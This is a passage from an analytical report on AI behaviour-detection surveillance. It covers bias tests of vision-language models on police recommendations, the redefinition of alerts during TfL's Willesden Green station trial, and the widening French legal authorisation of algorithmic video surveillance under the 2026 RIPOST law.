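| Model | "Yes" to a crime, all videos | "Yes" to the police, videos without a crime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures exclude its refusals, which made up about four in five of its responses to the police question. In one video, a visitor waits at a front door, looking at some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but still recommended calling the police because the person was "suspiciously lingering". It could easily give the same answer about the passenger on our bench.

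Jain and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a video affected the recommendation, holding the others constant. Darker skin didn't make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend calling the police. For Gemini it lowered the chance by about 6 percentage points, partly because the model gave more ambiguous answers about people with darker skin. The neighbourhood mattered more, although the prompts didn't mention it. Going from an area with no white residents to an all-white one lowered the estimated chance by 31 points for GPT-4 and 16 points for Gemini, but had no significant effect for Claude.

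The evidence for the neighbourhood result is mixed. The GPT-4 estimate uses only the 257 videos for which the model gave an answer. In a simpler comparison of videos without a crime, none of the models recommended calling the police significantly more often in areas where white residents were a minority. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas (64.7%) than in minority-white areas (51.8%). Depending on the comparison, the same model can therefore seem to recommend calling the police too often on people in minority neighbourhoods or not often enough for victims there.

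In all three models, night-time raised the chance of a recommendation to call the police by 33 to 48 percentage points. A nurse waiting at a friend's door after a late shift would be more likely to prompt that recommendation than someone waiting there at noon.

Earlier work did find racial bias. Jain and colleagues describe an experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) with computer-generated pictures of crime-related scenes, in which captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence or describe a weapon that wasn't there. In a caption-based system such as LAVAD, a nonexistent weapon in the caption would probably raise the anomaly score.

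All these models are now old. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight others, from LLaVA-1.6 to GPT-5.2, on 1,505 cropped photographs of adult faces. One of the questions was whether the person looked suspicious in the context of a public place. A face isn't enough to answer that, so the expected answer was "Cannot tell". On the nine multiple-choice questions about crime and security, the models gave the expected answer 60% of the time on average, ranging from 7% for Llama 3.2 Vision to 86% for GPT-5.2.

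The differences between groups were much smaller. On those questions, the average gap in unfavourable answers was 1.8 percentage points by gender, 2.1 by race and 1.2 by age. The gaps would also be small if a model called everybody suspicious.

A small gap can also be a large ratio when unfavourable answers are rare, as alerts usually are. In the healthcare questions, one model gave unfavourable answers for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but an alert system with those rates would flag 10 of every 10,000 Asian people who passed the camera and 90 of every 10,000 Black people. The ninefold ratio is uncertain because, with 171 Asian faces and a handful of questions, 0.1% is only one or two answers, and Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

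These percentages show that some models will judge a stranger's character from a face when the prompt invites them to. They don't predict how often a model would raise an alert in a station, because surveillance footage shows behaviour as well as faces. Asking whether somebody is on the track also gives a model much less opportunity to judge character from a face than asking whether they are suspicious.

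### Choosing the cameras

Even a detector with the same alert rate for everyone will flag one group more often if that group's members pass more of the cameras. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of software covering only one stadium stand, chosen because the crowd there is younger or more working-class. A Paris transport operator could similarly choose between Bir-Hakeim, near the Eiffel Tower, and Porte d'Aubervilliers, on the city's north-eastern edge, knowing that different people use them.

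The Comité d'évaluation found no sign that this had happened. RATP had chosen stations near large events or where many lines meet. SNCF allowed only managers to change the settings, so an operator couldn't redraw a zone around a group they disliked. The organisations also argued that the software detected everybody who entered a forbidden area, including their own staff.

The last argument is a good answer to the suspicion that the detector recognises some intruders and ignores others, but it doesn't apply to the choice of where to put the zones. France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who deals with discrimination, worried that authorities might use such software to find groups standing around in working-class districts. She accepted that the short list of permitted events reduced this risk. CNCDH points out that settings can also target people indirectly. For example, an operator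 who chooses which type of vehicle to detect may also be choosing which part of the population to watch.

Even when cameras are chosen for neutral reasons, they can watch some people more than others. Suppose a commuter spends ten minutes a day in view of the cameras at a busy interchange, and a homeless person spends eight hours there. If the software produces false alerts at the same rate per minute for everyone in view, the homeless person will get 48 times as many. A supplier could still truthfully report that the rate per minute was identical for both.

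### Does software reduce operators' bias?

People who watch cameras without software also have biases. Norris and Armstrong observed operators in British control rooms for *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999) and found that the operators disproportionately picked out men, young people and black people, often when nothing obvious in the person's behaviour explained it. Jain and colleagues cite research that found a similar bias among residents with doorbell cameras, whose posts on Ring's app disproportionately depicted people of colour as criminal or suspicious.

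A timer on a bench flags anyone who stays for ten minutes, whether a man in a suit or a teenager in a hood, even if the operator would never have looked at the man in the suit. The argument for automation is stronger for intrusion onto a railway line, because the danger is the same whoever is on the track and staff have good reason to respond every time.

The operator still decides what to do about the alert. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts about each of two groups, and the operator pursues 10 from one group and 30 from the other. The software has treated the groups equally, but one gets three times as much attention from security staff. The more alerts there are, the more the operator has to choose between them. Willesden Green's supervisors acknowledged only 36% of more than 4,500 safeguarding alerts, a total that again includes tests. TfL doesn't report whether the people in the acknowledged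 alerts differed from the people in the rest.

An alert may also make a biased decision look more objective. An operator who follows a teenager for wearing a hood would otherwise have to find some reason for it, but after an alert they can point to the software, even if they ignored five similar alerts about other people. Where officers' decisions become training labels, as they have in Mannheim, their preference for pursuing certain people can also be built into the detector.

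Automation is therefore most likely to reduce bias when the definition describes a physical danger and staff have to respond to every alert, and least likely to when abnormal behaviour is defined as "suspicious" and operators can choose which alerts to pursue. A control room could test this by comparing the people its operators pursue with the software on and with it off. No such comparison from the French, London or German trials appears to be public.

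## How one London station's alerts were redefined during a trial

TfL's trial at Willesden Green grew out of an effort to reduce injuries to passengers. By the time it ended in September 2023, more than half of its alerts were about fare evasion. The alerts changed one at a time, usually for a good reason, and TfL's end-of-trial review explains most of the changes.

In February 2021, Virgin Media O2 showed London Underground's customer safety group some software it had supplied to Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks. The group wanted to try it, and TfL chose Willesden Green because it was a busy local station with few staff. The station's cameras were analogue and about 20 years old, and their picture quality limited most alerts to zones drawn on the image.

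TfL started with 77 possible uses, gave 33 of them high or medium priority, and settled on 11 groups after talks with station staff and specialists. Some groups contained several alerts, and others only collected statistics. These are the main counts:

| Group | Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Using a platform-end gate or entering an unused platform | Over 7,000 |
| Safeguarding | Over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
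| | On a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| | Loitering in a safeguarding area for more than 10 minutes | 433 |
| | Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| | Loitering in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes | 20 |
| Crime and antisocial behaviour | Unfolded bike or e-scooter | 644 |
| | Raised arms | 66 |
| | Weapon | 6 |
| | Smoking or vaping | 4 |
| Stranded customers | Unable to get through the gates or stuck on the stairs | 127 |
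| Unattended items | Bag or package left in the station | 76 |
| Mobility assistance | Wheelchair | 59 |
| Fare evasion | Jumping, crawling, pushing or tailgating through the gates | Over 26,000 |

The alert counts include tests. Before launching each alert, staff acted out the event, sometimes for days, to train the software and check it. For the weapon alert, a police firearms officer walked round the closed station with a machete and a handgun. Nobody reported a real weapon during the trial, so the six weapon alerts probably all came from tests or mistakes.

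### From aggression to raised arms

TfL lacked training data for aggression, so it used raised arms as a proxy, describing the gesture as common in aggressive situations. O'Malley reports in *Test tube* that this sometimes caused false positives when people had just put their arms in the air. A person who threatened staff while keeping their hands in their pockets would not trigger an alert.

The trial couldn't show how well raised arms worked as a proxy. There were 66 alerts, but no violence against staff was reported, so there were no known incidents that the software could have detected or missed.

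But TfL found another use for the alert. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach their radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. This use doesn't depend on whether aggressive people usually raise their arms, because the gesture is a deliberate signal. The supervisor would still have to tell a colleague in trouble from a passenger stretching.

### Litter, scooters and train drivers

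The first alert TfL launched was for litter. The software was very accurate at finding newspapers and paper cups that passengers had left behind, but nearly all of these alerts would count as operational false positives. The station already had a regular cleaning schedule, so staff found the alerts frustrating and TfL switched them off.

Station staff hadn't asked for alerts about bikes and scooters, but TfL wanted to know whether the software could detect them. The software couldn't distinguish a folding bike that was unfolded from an ordinary bike, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. After several months of false alerts, TfL switched off both detectors.

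The gate alert was meant to tell staff when anybody went through the gates at the ends of the platforms, which lead to areas closed to the public. But train drivers set it off too. Whenever a train terminated at Willesden Green, the driver helped to check that everyone had got off, and this triggered the alert at one of the gates. One of the trial's design principles was that the software could distinguish staff from customers, but evidently this didn't prevent the alerts. TfL removed that gate from the system, so a trespasser who used it afterwards would not have triggered an alert either.

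Night-shift supervisors asked for every alert except the person-on-track alert to be turned off while the station was closed, because they already knew who was working there. TfL lists this among the changes it made after feedback. The change is sensible if supervisors know who is in the building, but it also turns off access alerts, which are meant to detect people such as night-time intruders.

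### Parents at the ticket gates

The fare-evasion triggers came last. Because of concerns about violence, TfL had agreed with the trade unions that these triggers would not alert station staff, so at first the software only collected data.

One trigger was tailgating, where two people go through a gate on one ticket. TfL soon noticed that these alerts spiked when children were travelling to and from school. The software was correctly detecting pairs of people passing through together, but they were parents and children.

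TfL marked the alerts about parents and children as "Invalid", then configured the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate. "Invalid" was meant for technical false positives, but the parents and children did meet the definition of tailgating, so TfL was recording a fault in the definition as a fault in the detector.

The new rule uses height as a proxy for age, so it can still flag a tall ten-year-old walking behind a parent and may miss an adult who ducks low enough. It must still have removed many useless alerts, and an outsider could understand it without knowing anything about neural networks.

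### Retraining on missed cases

TfL's project team also watched several hours of CCTV recordings and noted each fare evader the software had missed. They used these cases to retrain it, and the number of alerts rose sharply. The software issued over 26,000 alerts from 1 November 2022 to 30 September 2023, or about 78 a day. In June 2023 it issued 3,802, or about 127 a day.

The increase doesn't mean that more people were evading fares. If 200 people a day push through the gates and recall rises from 20% to 60%, the daily count rises from 40 to 120 with no change in behaviour. (These figures are invented, because TfL published no recall for any of its alerts.)

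June's total is roughly one alert for every 200 entries and exits, based on the station's traffic before the pandemic. The London Assembly's *Put more staff at ticket gates to stem fare evasion* (2025) puts evasion across TfL's services at more than 3% of journeys. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a camera can't detect a passenger who walks through normally with the wrong ticket. But the alert count is still a poor estimate of how many people travelled without paying.

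TfL had planned for revenue staff to check each alert. Because there were so many alerts and TfL considered the detections highly accurate, it set the system to acknowledge them automatically. This was practical, but it ended routine checking of the largest group of alerts in the trial. Retraining a detector on cases it missed tends to make it raise alerts more readily, so someone should check for new false positives at that point.

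### Unblurring faces

TfL originally promised to blur all faces and to keep images of each incident for only 14 days. Towards the end of the first six months, it extended the trial for another six. It listed ten new requirements for the fare-evasion alerts, and the first was to unblur faces. Others were to identify repeat offenders, link several alerts to one person, search and export the records, and keep repeat offenders' images for longer than 14 days.

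The new process was meant to work like this:

1. A member of staff at the gates sees someone evade a fare and reports it in an app for workplace aggression and antisocial behaviour.
2. A revenue inspector looks for an alert that matches the report, and asks the member of staff whether the images show the same person.
3. The inspector looks through other alerts for that person and links any they find.
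4. If the linked alerts show a pattern, such as weekday mornings between 7:00 and 7:30, inspectors go to the station at that time and stop the person.

The software did not use facial recognition, so the inspector had to match faces by eye. Any prosecution would have relied on witness statements from staff, and TfL's privacy assessment rules out using an alert to decide whether someone has committed an offence. TfL was also discussing whether to send images of prolific evaders to the British Transport Police, who might be able to find their names and addresses.

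Staff filed only a handful of reports, too few to build a case against anyone, and TfL ran out of time. Staff shortages sometimes left the gates open with nobody there to make a report. The second phase therefore removed an important privacy protection without producing any prosecution cases.

The paperwork didn't keep up with the change. The privacy team signed off the updated assessment in August 2023, with about six weeks of the trial left. It rated the risk to individuals as low, partly because images were blurred, but fare-evasion images would not be blurred, according to another part of the same form. The comment about blurring may have been left over from an earlier version. The form also still described fare-evasion data as being for analysis, and it included a proposal to monitor the "audio" of violent incidents, although the cameras had no microphones.

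TfL may never have kept images for longer than 14 days. The assessment keeps that limit but allows four years for data about the alerts, such as the time, camera and type of event. Asked how much control passengers would have over the use of their data, TfL answered "None". Staff had more influence. TfL began consulting the unions in August 2021 and promised not to use the system to discipline staff, measure their performance or replace them. There is no sign that it broke any of those promises.

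### Repair or drift

Some of these changes were repairs that made the software better at its existing job, while others gave it a different job. One way to tell them apart is to check the alerts that a change adds or removes against the old definition. The change is a repair if the added alerts are correct by that definition, or if the removed ones are wrong.

Retraining the system on missed fare evaders was a repair, to the extent that the extra alerts were correct. Replacing a faulty processor that had kept planned tests from appearing on the dashboard was also a repair. Removing the platform gate from the area that triggered alerts was drift, because the driver really had gone through the gate.

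It is harder to say whether excluding the parents was drift or a repair. TfL described the behaviour both as two people passing through on one ticket and as somebody evading a fare. The alerts about parents were correct under the first description and wrong under the second, so the answer depends on which one counts as the specification.

The trial produced at least five kinds of objective drift:

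| Kind of drift | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted proxy | Aggression became raised arms | Stretching can raise an alert, and aggression without the gesture can't |
| Retuned setting | One gate removed, most alerts off at night | Trespassers there or then go undetected along with staff |
| Relabelled error | Parent-and-child tailgating marked "Invalid" | A correct detection becomes a mistake |
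| Dropped use | Litter, bike and scooter alerts switched off | The system no longer looks for something it was installed to find |
| New purpose | Images used to identify repeat fare evaders | The same detection has more serious consequences for the person |

Drift can also happen when nobody edits anything, as it did when the floor alert began picking out rough sleepers.

Most of the changes to the alerts at Willesden Green were harmless or helpful. Supervisors were better off without alerts about paper cups, for example. But the changes make it hard for a later reader to work out what an alert meant at a given time. This matters because TfL wanted to use the data to study trends in behaviour. Fare-evasion alerts rose by 14% between May and June 2023, which could be due to passengers, retraining, the height rule or how often the gates were open, and the review gives no dates for the software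 changes. A log of each change, with its date, reason and expected effect on the count, would have helped.

### One per cent invalid

According to TfL, staff acknowledged over 60% of alerts and recorded only 1% as "Invalid". These figures are weak evidence that the alerts had a precision of 99%.

The first difficulty is that staff did not assess every alert. Of about 44,000 alerts in the trial, just over 19,000 went to supervisors. If staff acknowledged 60% of those and marked 1% of the 19,000 as invalid, they accepted about 59% and gave no verdict on the other 40%. Even if every verdict was right, precision by the system's definition could be between 59% and 99%.

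TfL had agreed with the unions that supervisors' use of the system would be voluntary. Twenty-five supervisors and managers used it, some on every shift, but others had forgotten their passwords or weren't interested, and use declined towards the end. The people who kept responding may have been the ones who found the alerts most useful. Staff acknowledged 63% of crime and antisocial behaviour alerts, a much higher share than for safeguarding alerts.

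A second problem is the "Valid (No Action Required)" button. TfL's example of when to press it was a member of staff entering a restricted area. Discarded newspapers and train drivers belong in the same category, so some of the alerts that annoyed staff most would have had no effect on the 1% figure. TfL didn't publish how many alerts were in each of the two "Valid" categories, the figure a control room would most want to know.

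The 1% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the review. One per cent of 19,000 alerts is 190, but bikes and scooters alone raised 644, and TfL switched those alerts off because so many were false. If staff acknowledged 63% of them, the average for that group, they judged about 400. Perhaps many of the 644 came from tests with real e-scooters, supervisors pressed "Valid" for alerts that were wrong, or TfL calculated the 1% from a different total.

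The alert totals are unclear. TfL describes the remaining 25,000 alerts in one place as acknowledged automatically and in another as collected only for statistics. But alerts for fare evasion and prams, both meant for statistics, total over 30,000.

Even response times are difficult to interpret. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average. TfL responded by having the system automatically acknowledge any alert left unanswered for an hour, which would lower the average even if staff reached passengers no sooner.

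### What TfL gained

TfL was pleased with the trial. It reports that the software detected several people who had fallen and needed help, and others sitting with their legs over the platform edge. Supervisors sent staff in response to alerts about people in closed areas or on the track, and staff also investigated unattended items.

More than 300 alerts led a supervisor to make an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind the yellow line, which is the most specific benefit of the trial. If all of these came from the 2,194 yellow-line alerts, about one in seven of those alerts led to an announcement. An announcement takes little effort and doesn't single anyone out for questioning, so a fairly high rate of unnecessary alerts might be acceptable.

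It is not known whether the announcements prevented any injuries. The review doesn't compare injuries before and during the trial, and one station probably had too few in a year for a comparison to show much. The review also doesn't establish how often staff would have noticed the falls anyway. TfL has reasonable evidence that the system alerted supervisors to some things they wanted to know about, but not that it made the station safer.

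### After the trial

In December 2023 TfL planned to expand the fare-evasion work. Lydall, in *AI trials on Tube to tackle the £130m scourge of fare dodging*, and Time Out's *AI is being used to catch fare dodgers on the London Underground* (2023) both describe software that could identify passengers "likely" to jump the barriers. TfL's documents describe something less ambitious, which detected people as they went through. Siwan Hayward, TfL's director of security, policing and enforcement, said that it wasn't a facial recognition tool. (The live facial recognition in TfL's *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations* (2026) is a separate police trial.)

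TfL later told O'Malley that it was considering the design and scope of a second phase, and that any wider roll-out would depend on a full consultation. It doesn't appear to have announced either since.

TfL now relies more on officers to enforce fares. Its strategy summary, *Revenue protection*, concentrates on passengers who "deliberately evade" fares. The gate software couldn't detect intent, because someone who pushes through after their card fails looks much like someone who never meant to pay. In October 2026, TfL and the British Transport Police started Operation Vector, which sends plain-clothes officers to stations where data and staff reports suggest that evasion is common. In the first month, they stopped 467 people, issued 156 penalty fares and reported 175 people for possible prosecution (Jaffer, 2026, *Inside TfL's crackdown on North Greenwich station's 'barrier bumpers'*).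 A similar approach was planned for Willesden Green, where staff had submitted too few reports for inspectors to act on.

TfL continued the safety work with much narrower definitions. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) reports that by January 2025 TfL was "prioritising work" on AI for platform safety. At Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, TfL was already testing software that detects objects on the rails and ignores trains. BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* reports that TfL hoped to begin similar trials elsewhere in the second half of the year.

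TfL's *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025), a procurement notice published that August, set out a £360,000 trial on the Piccadilly line. Bosch would combine video with ultrasonic sensors to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge. Like detecting intrusion onto the track, this doesn't require the system to infer anyone's state of mind. TfL planned a shadow trial, in which the system runs without being used in live operations, followed by a live trial if the results were good enough. TfL's *Platform Train Interface Trial* (2026), the contract notice published the following July, described a "limited-scope" project with laboratory tests and a shadow trial at one station, but didn't mention a live trial.

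## How the permitted purposes widen

TfL gave its fare-evasion images a new purpose without asking Parliament. French police and transport operators can't repurpose the software from the Paris Games this way, because a law fixes what they may use it for. Each extension of the permitted uses has therefore left a public record.

### From the Games to 2030

The law of 19 May 2023 allowed the software at sporting, recreational and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. France's Constitutional Council had cleared the law two days earlier in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), on the condition that prefects end an authorisation as soon as the reasons for it no longer apply.

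The trial expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to prolong it in a law on transport security, but the Council struck out the extension on 24 April on procedural grounds, without objecting to the software itself. An amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill, and the extension had none. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the software, cited this rule from the ruling in a later submission to the Council.

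The government next used the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps to renew the trial, but only until 2027, about two years before those Games.

Article 19 of the interior minister's public-order bill, known as RIPOST, then proposed extending the trial until the end of 2030 and allowing the software in more places. Senators debated the article on 20 May 2026, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026). In June, a committee of the National Assembly deleted it at the request of the Socialist group. In *Amendement n° CL318*, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) argued that evaluations had shown the software to be ineffective, a harsher judgement than the official evaluation, where results varied widely between events. They also quoted a legal argument about automation bias, that operators have a reason to agree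 with the software because the system records each alert and they may later have to justify ignoring one.

The members who signed the amendment included Sacha Houlié, who had argued in 2023 that such software would have prevented the Nice attack.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government proposed restoring the article, and the Assembly agreed. A joint committee of both houses settled the wording, which became Article 50 of the final text of 21 July. The trial now ends on 31 December 2030. Some accounts give 2027, which was the end date in the Winter Games law before Article 50 replaced it.

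RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August but struck down several provisions. Article 50 remained in the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The Council may not have reviewed that article, since it usually examines only those that someone has challenged or that it chooses to raise itself.

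### A month, three months, or as long as the cameras

Article 50 keeps the 2023 purpose and the requirement that the software detect only "predetermined events". What it changes is where the authorities can use the software, and for how long. These are the limits in the text published by the Assemblée nationale:

| Where | Longest single authorisation |
|---|---|
| Exposed events of any kind, their surroundings and the transport serving them | One month, renewable |
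| Listed places at permanent risk | As long as the authorisation for the cameras themselves |
| Listed places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Drones | As long as the authorisation for the drone |

La Quadrature du Net focuses on the three-month limit, saying that renewals could make an authorisation almost permanent in practice. The rule for places at permanent risk allows even longer use without renewal. French camera authorisations can last five years, so a prefect could approve the software at such a place in late 2026 and not have to renew the approval before the trial ends. The authorisation must stop when its conditions no longer hold, but it is hard to say when that would happen at a place whose risk is permanent by definition.

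The interior minister decides which buildings and places go on the list. The government gave a tourist site as an example. In September 2026 the list was still unknown, and La Quadrature du Net warned that it could affect every town in France. Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026) proposed adding public roads to the text in *Amendement n° 847*, but they didn't put the amendment to the vote. Leaving them out may matter little, because the permission extends to the surroundings of each listed place, which in a city are mostly streets.

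Events no longer have to be sporting, recreational or cultural. The government gave an international summit as its example, but the new wording does not obviously exclude a large demonstration. In October, two senators published a report on protest policing whose proposals would widen surveillance, including algorithmic video, according to Au Poste's strongly critical *Maintien de l’ordre* (2026). Another bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), would make the software generally available. It went to the Senate's law committee in May, eight days before senators debated a further "experimental" period.

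### From crowds to shoplifters

A separate bill by Paul Midy, a member of parliament, would let shops use live detection against theft. The version the Assemblée nationale adopted covers predetermined events that may reveal "the risk of theft", and requires shops to tell the public about the software. Investigators can already run software over recorded footage in a criminal case, as the Assemblée nationale's law committee explains in its report.

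The bill then stalled. Midy tried to put its contents into RIPOST, but the joint committee removed them, so as of September 2026 no law allowed shops to do this. La Quadrature du Net says products like Veesion's, which analyse shoppers' movements, are still widely used even though both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, have found them unlawful.

Crowd software and theft software can share a camera, a person detector and much of their code, but theft alerts are harder to check. Density is a physical quantity that an operator can judge by looking at the crowd, while theft depends on whether somebody means to pay. Until the shopper passes the till, the software can detect only a proxy, such as a hand going into a bag, and many honest customers carry their shopping in their own bags. Reviewing the clip may not help much, because it shows the reviewer the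 same proxy.

The base rate changes too. In an invented example, both detectors have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. One checks a stadium exit every minute for five hours, and the other checks each customer in a shop once.

| | Stadium exit | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 300 minutes | 2,000 customers |
| Real events | 30 minutes over the density limit | 10 thefts |
| True alerts | 24 | 8 |
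| False alerts | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| Precision by the system's definition | 82% | 17% |

With the same error rates, five out of six theft alerts are about honest customers. A false crowd alert might make a steward hold a gate for a minute, without anyone being accused, but a false theft alert can lead a guard to search someone's bag in front of the neighbours. Most of that harm falls on the customer, so the shop has a reason to set the threshold too low.

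The people who respond also differ. Article 50 refers to action by "the competent security services", while the shop bill refers only to "appropriate measures", which a shop assistant could take. One amendment from the Assemblée nationale would require the government to set training rules for staff who receive the alerts, and to publish an evaluation. Another copied the 2023 safeguards almost word for word. It would ban facial recognition, limit the software to drawing attention to an event, and keep it under human control. These rules suit both uses, but they don't make an alert about a hand in a bag more likely to be correct.

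### The AI Act and intentions

The EU's AI Act appears to impose few specific duties on software that measures crowd density or detects a person on a railway track. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices, including most live facial recognition by police in public places and predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will offend. Such software does neither, and it doesn't appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

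The list does include emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring a person's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data can include the way a body moves, even if nobody uses it to identify the person. The Act's preamble excludes the mere detection of an obvious gesture or movement, unless the purpose is to infer an emotion. A detector for raised arms would therefore probably fall outside the definition, but it could fall inside if it were sold as a way to find angry people. The status of theft software could similarly depend largely on how the supplier describes it, because software that reports a hand entering a bag detects a movement, while software that reports an attempt to steal arguably infers an intention.

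Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list. The Act contains no general ban on untested behaviour detection under either timetable. In France, the stricter limits come from data protection law and the need for Parliament to authorise this use of street cameras.

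Britain has no equivalent of the French list. Its police rely on general powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. In the consultation it opened in December 2025, the Home Office described behaviour detection as "inferential" technology and considered bringing it into a new legal framework along with facial recognition. But the proposal concerned law enforcement, so it might not cover a transport operator that uses similar software for safety or to help passengers, as TfL did at Willesden Green.

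The French trial's limits, including a date and a type of event, are written into law, so everyone can see when the government changes them. This may be partly why the trial looks more prone to creep than British practice. TfL's move from aggregate statistics to identifying repeat fare evaders was at least as large a change of purpose, but the public could follow it only through TfL's own documents.

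### Is it function creep if Parliament votes for it?

La Quadrature du Net calls the French sequence a "strategy of small steps" that prevents a real public debate. But Parliament debated and voted on every extension, and opponents sometimes won. They stopped one extension in the Constitutional Council, deleted another in committee, and kept shop theft out of the final law. The Winter Games law reversed the first of these wins, and the full Assembly reversed the second within weeks. Only the exclusion of shop theft has lasted so far.

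If function creep means a new purpose, the government has a good case that Article 50 shows none, since the purpose clause still covers only terrorism and serious harm. La Quadrature du Net objects that prefects have interpreted the clause broadly enough to include Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. These choices are understandable, as organisers cancelled three of Swift's concerts in Vienna in August 2024 because of a suspected terrorist plot. But almost any crowded place carries some risk of this kind, so the purpose clause does little to limit where the software is used.

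The original law limited the software to particular events, for a trial of under two years. The trial will now run for more than seven and a half years from the 2023 law, including the gap in 2025, and can cover places where no event is happening. Members of parliament voted for these changes too, but as part of a law of more than fifty articles, whose subjects ranged from illegal raves to bar closures. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026) shows that the final debate on this law began at 9:30 p.m., in the last sitting of an extraordinary session.

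The government's reasons for the extension are a bigger problem. It argued that using the software more often and in more varied places would make the final evaluation more informative. That is reasonable after a short first trial dominated by one summer's events. But if good results justify an extension because the software works, and poor results justify one because it needs more testing, no result can end the trial. Parliament could have avoided this by setting a minimum precision, judged by usefulness, for each type of event the software detects, and dropping any type that failed.

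Some uses have spread without a vote. The CNIL inspected Nice's city offices in April 2023, before the Olympics law came into force. In November 2024 it ordered the city to hand over an impact assessment for two detectors, "line crossing" and "intrusion zone", and to seek the CNIL's opinion on them. The dispute reached the Conseil d'État. Shops have already installed software that the bill would make lawful. The argument that Parliament voted on each step is wrong in both cases, which are the clearest examples of function creep in France.

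### Limits that held and limits that moved

The ban on facial recognition has remained in place since 2023, and Article 50 does not change it. The rule that an alert can't by itself justify a decision about a person has also remained, although it depends on operators feeling free to disagree with the software. The text now includes the Constitutional Council's 2023 condition that an authorisation must end when the grounds for it no longer exist.

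Operators can't add events such as begging or fly-tipping to the list of eight themselves. The government has more freedom, because ministers set the list by decree and could change it by another decree, as long as the change stays within the purpose clause.

Article 45 of the RIPOST law also allows a three-year trial of software that detects behaviour from number-plate records rather than video, searching for vehicle movements that suggest organised crime or certain thefts. Again, an alert alone can't justify a decision. But the public will know much less about what this software looks for, because the decree that sets the search criteria will be secret and the government has to disclose only the general sense of the CNIL's opinion on it. Drivers won't be able to find out which movements count as suspicious or challenge the criteria.

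The end date has been the weakest limit on the video trial. It forced the government to return to Parliament, and the authorisation lapsed for a time in 2025, but Parliament has since moved the date twice. Independent evaluation is also less secure than it was. The Comité d'évaluation published its report on the first trial before the latest extension, and opponents drew much of their material from it. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the government would reappoint the committee.
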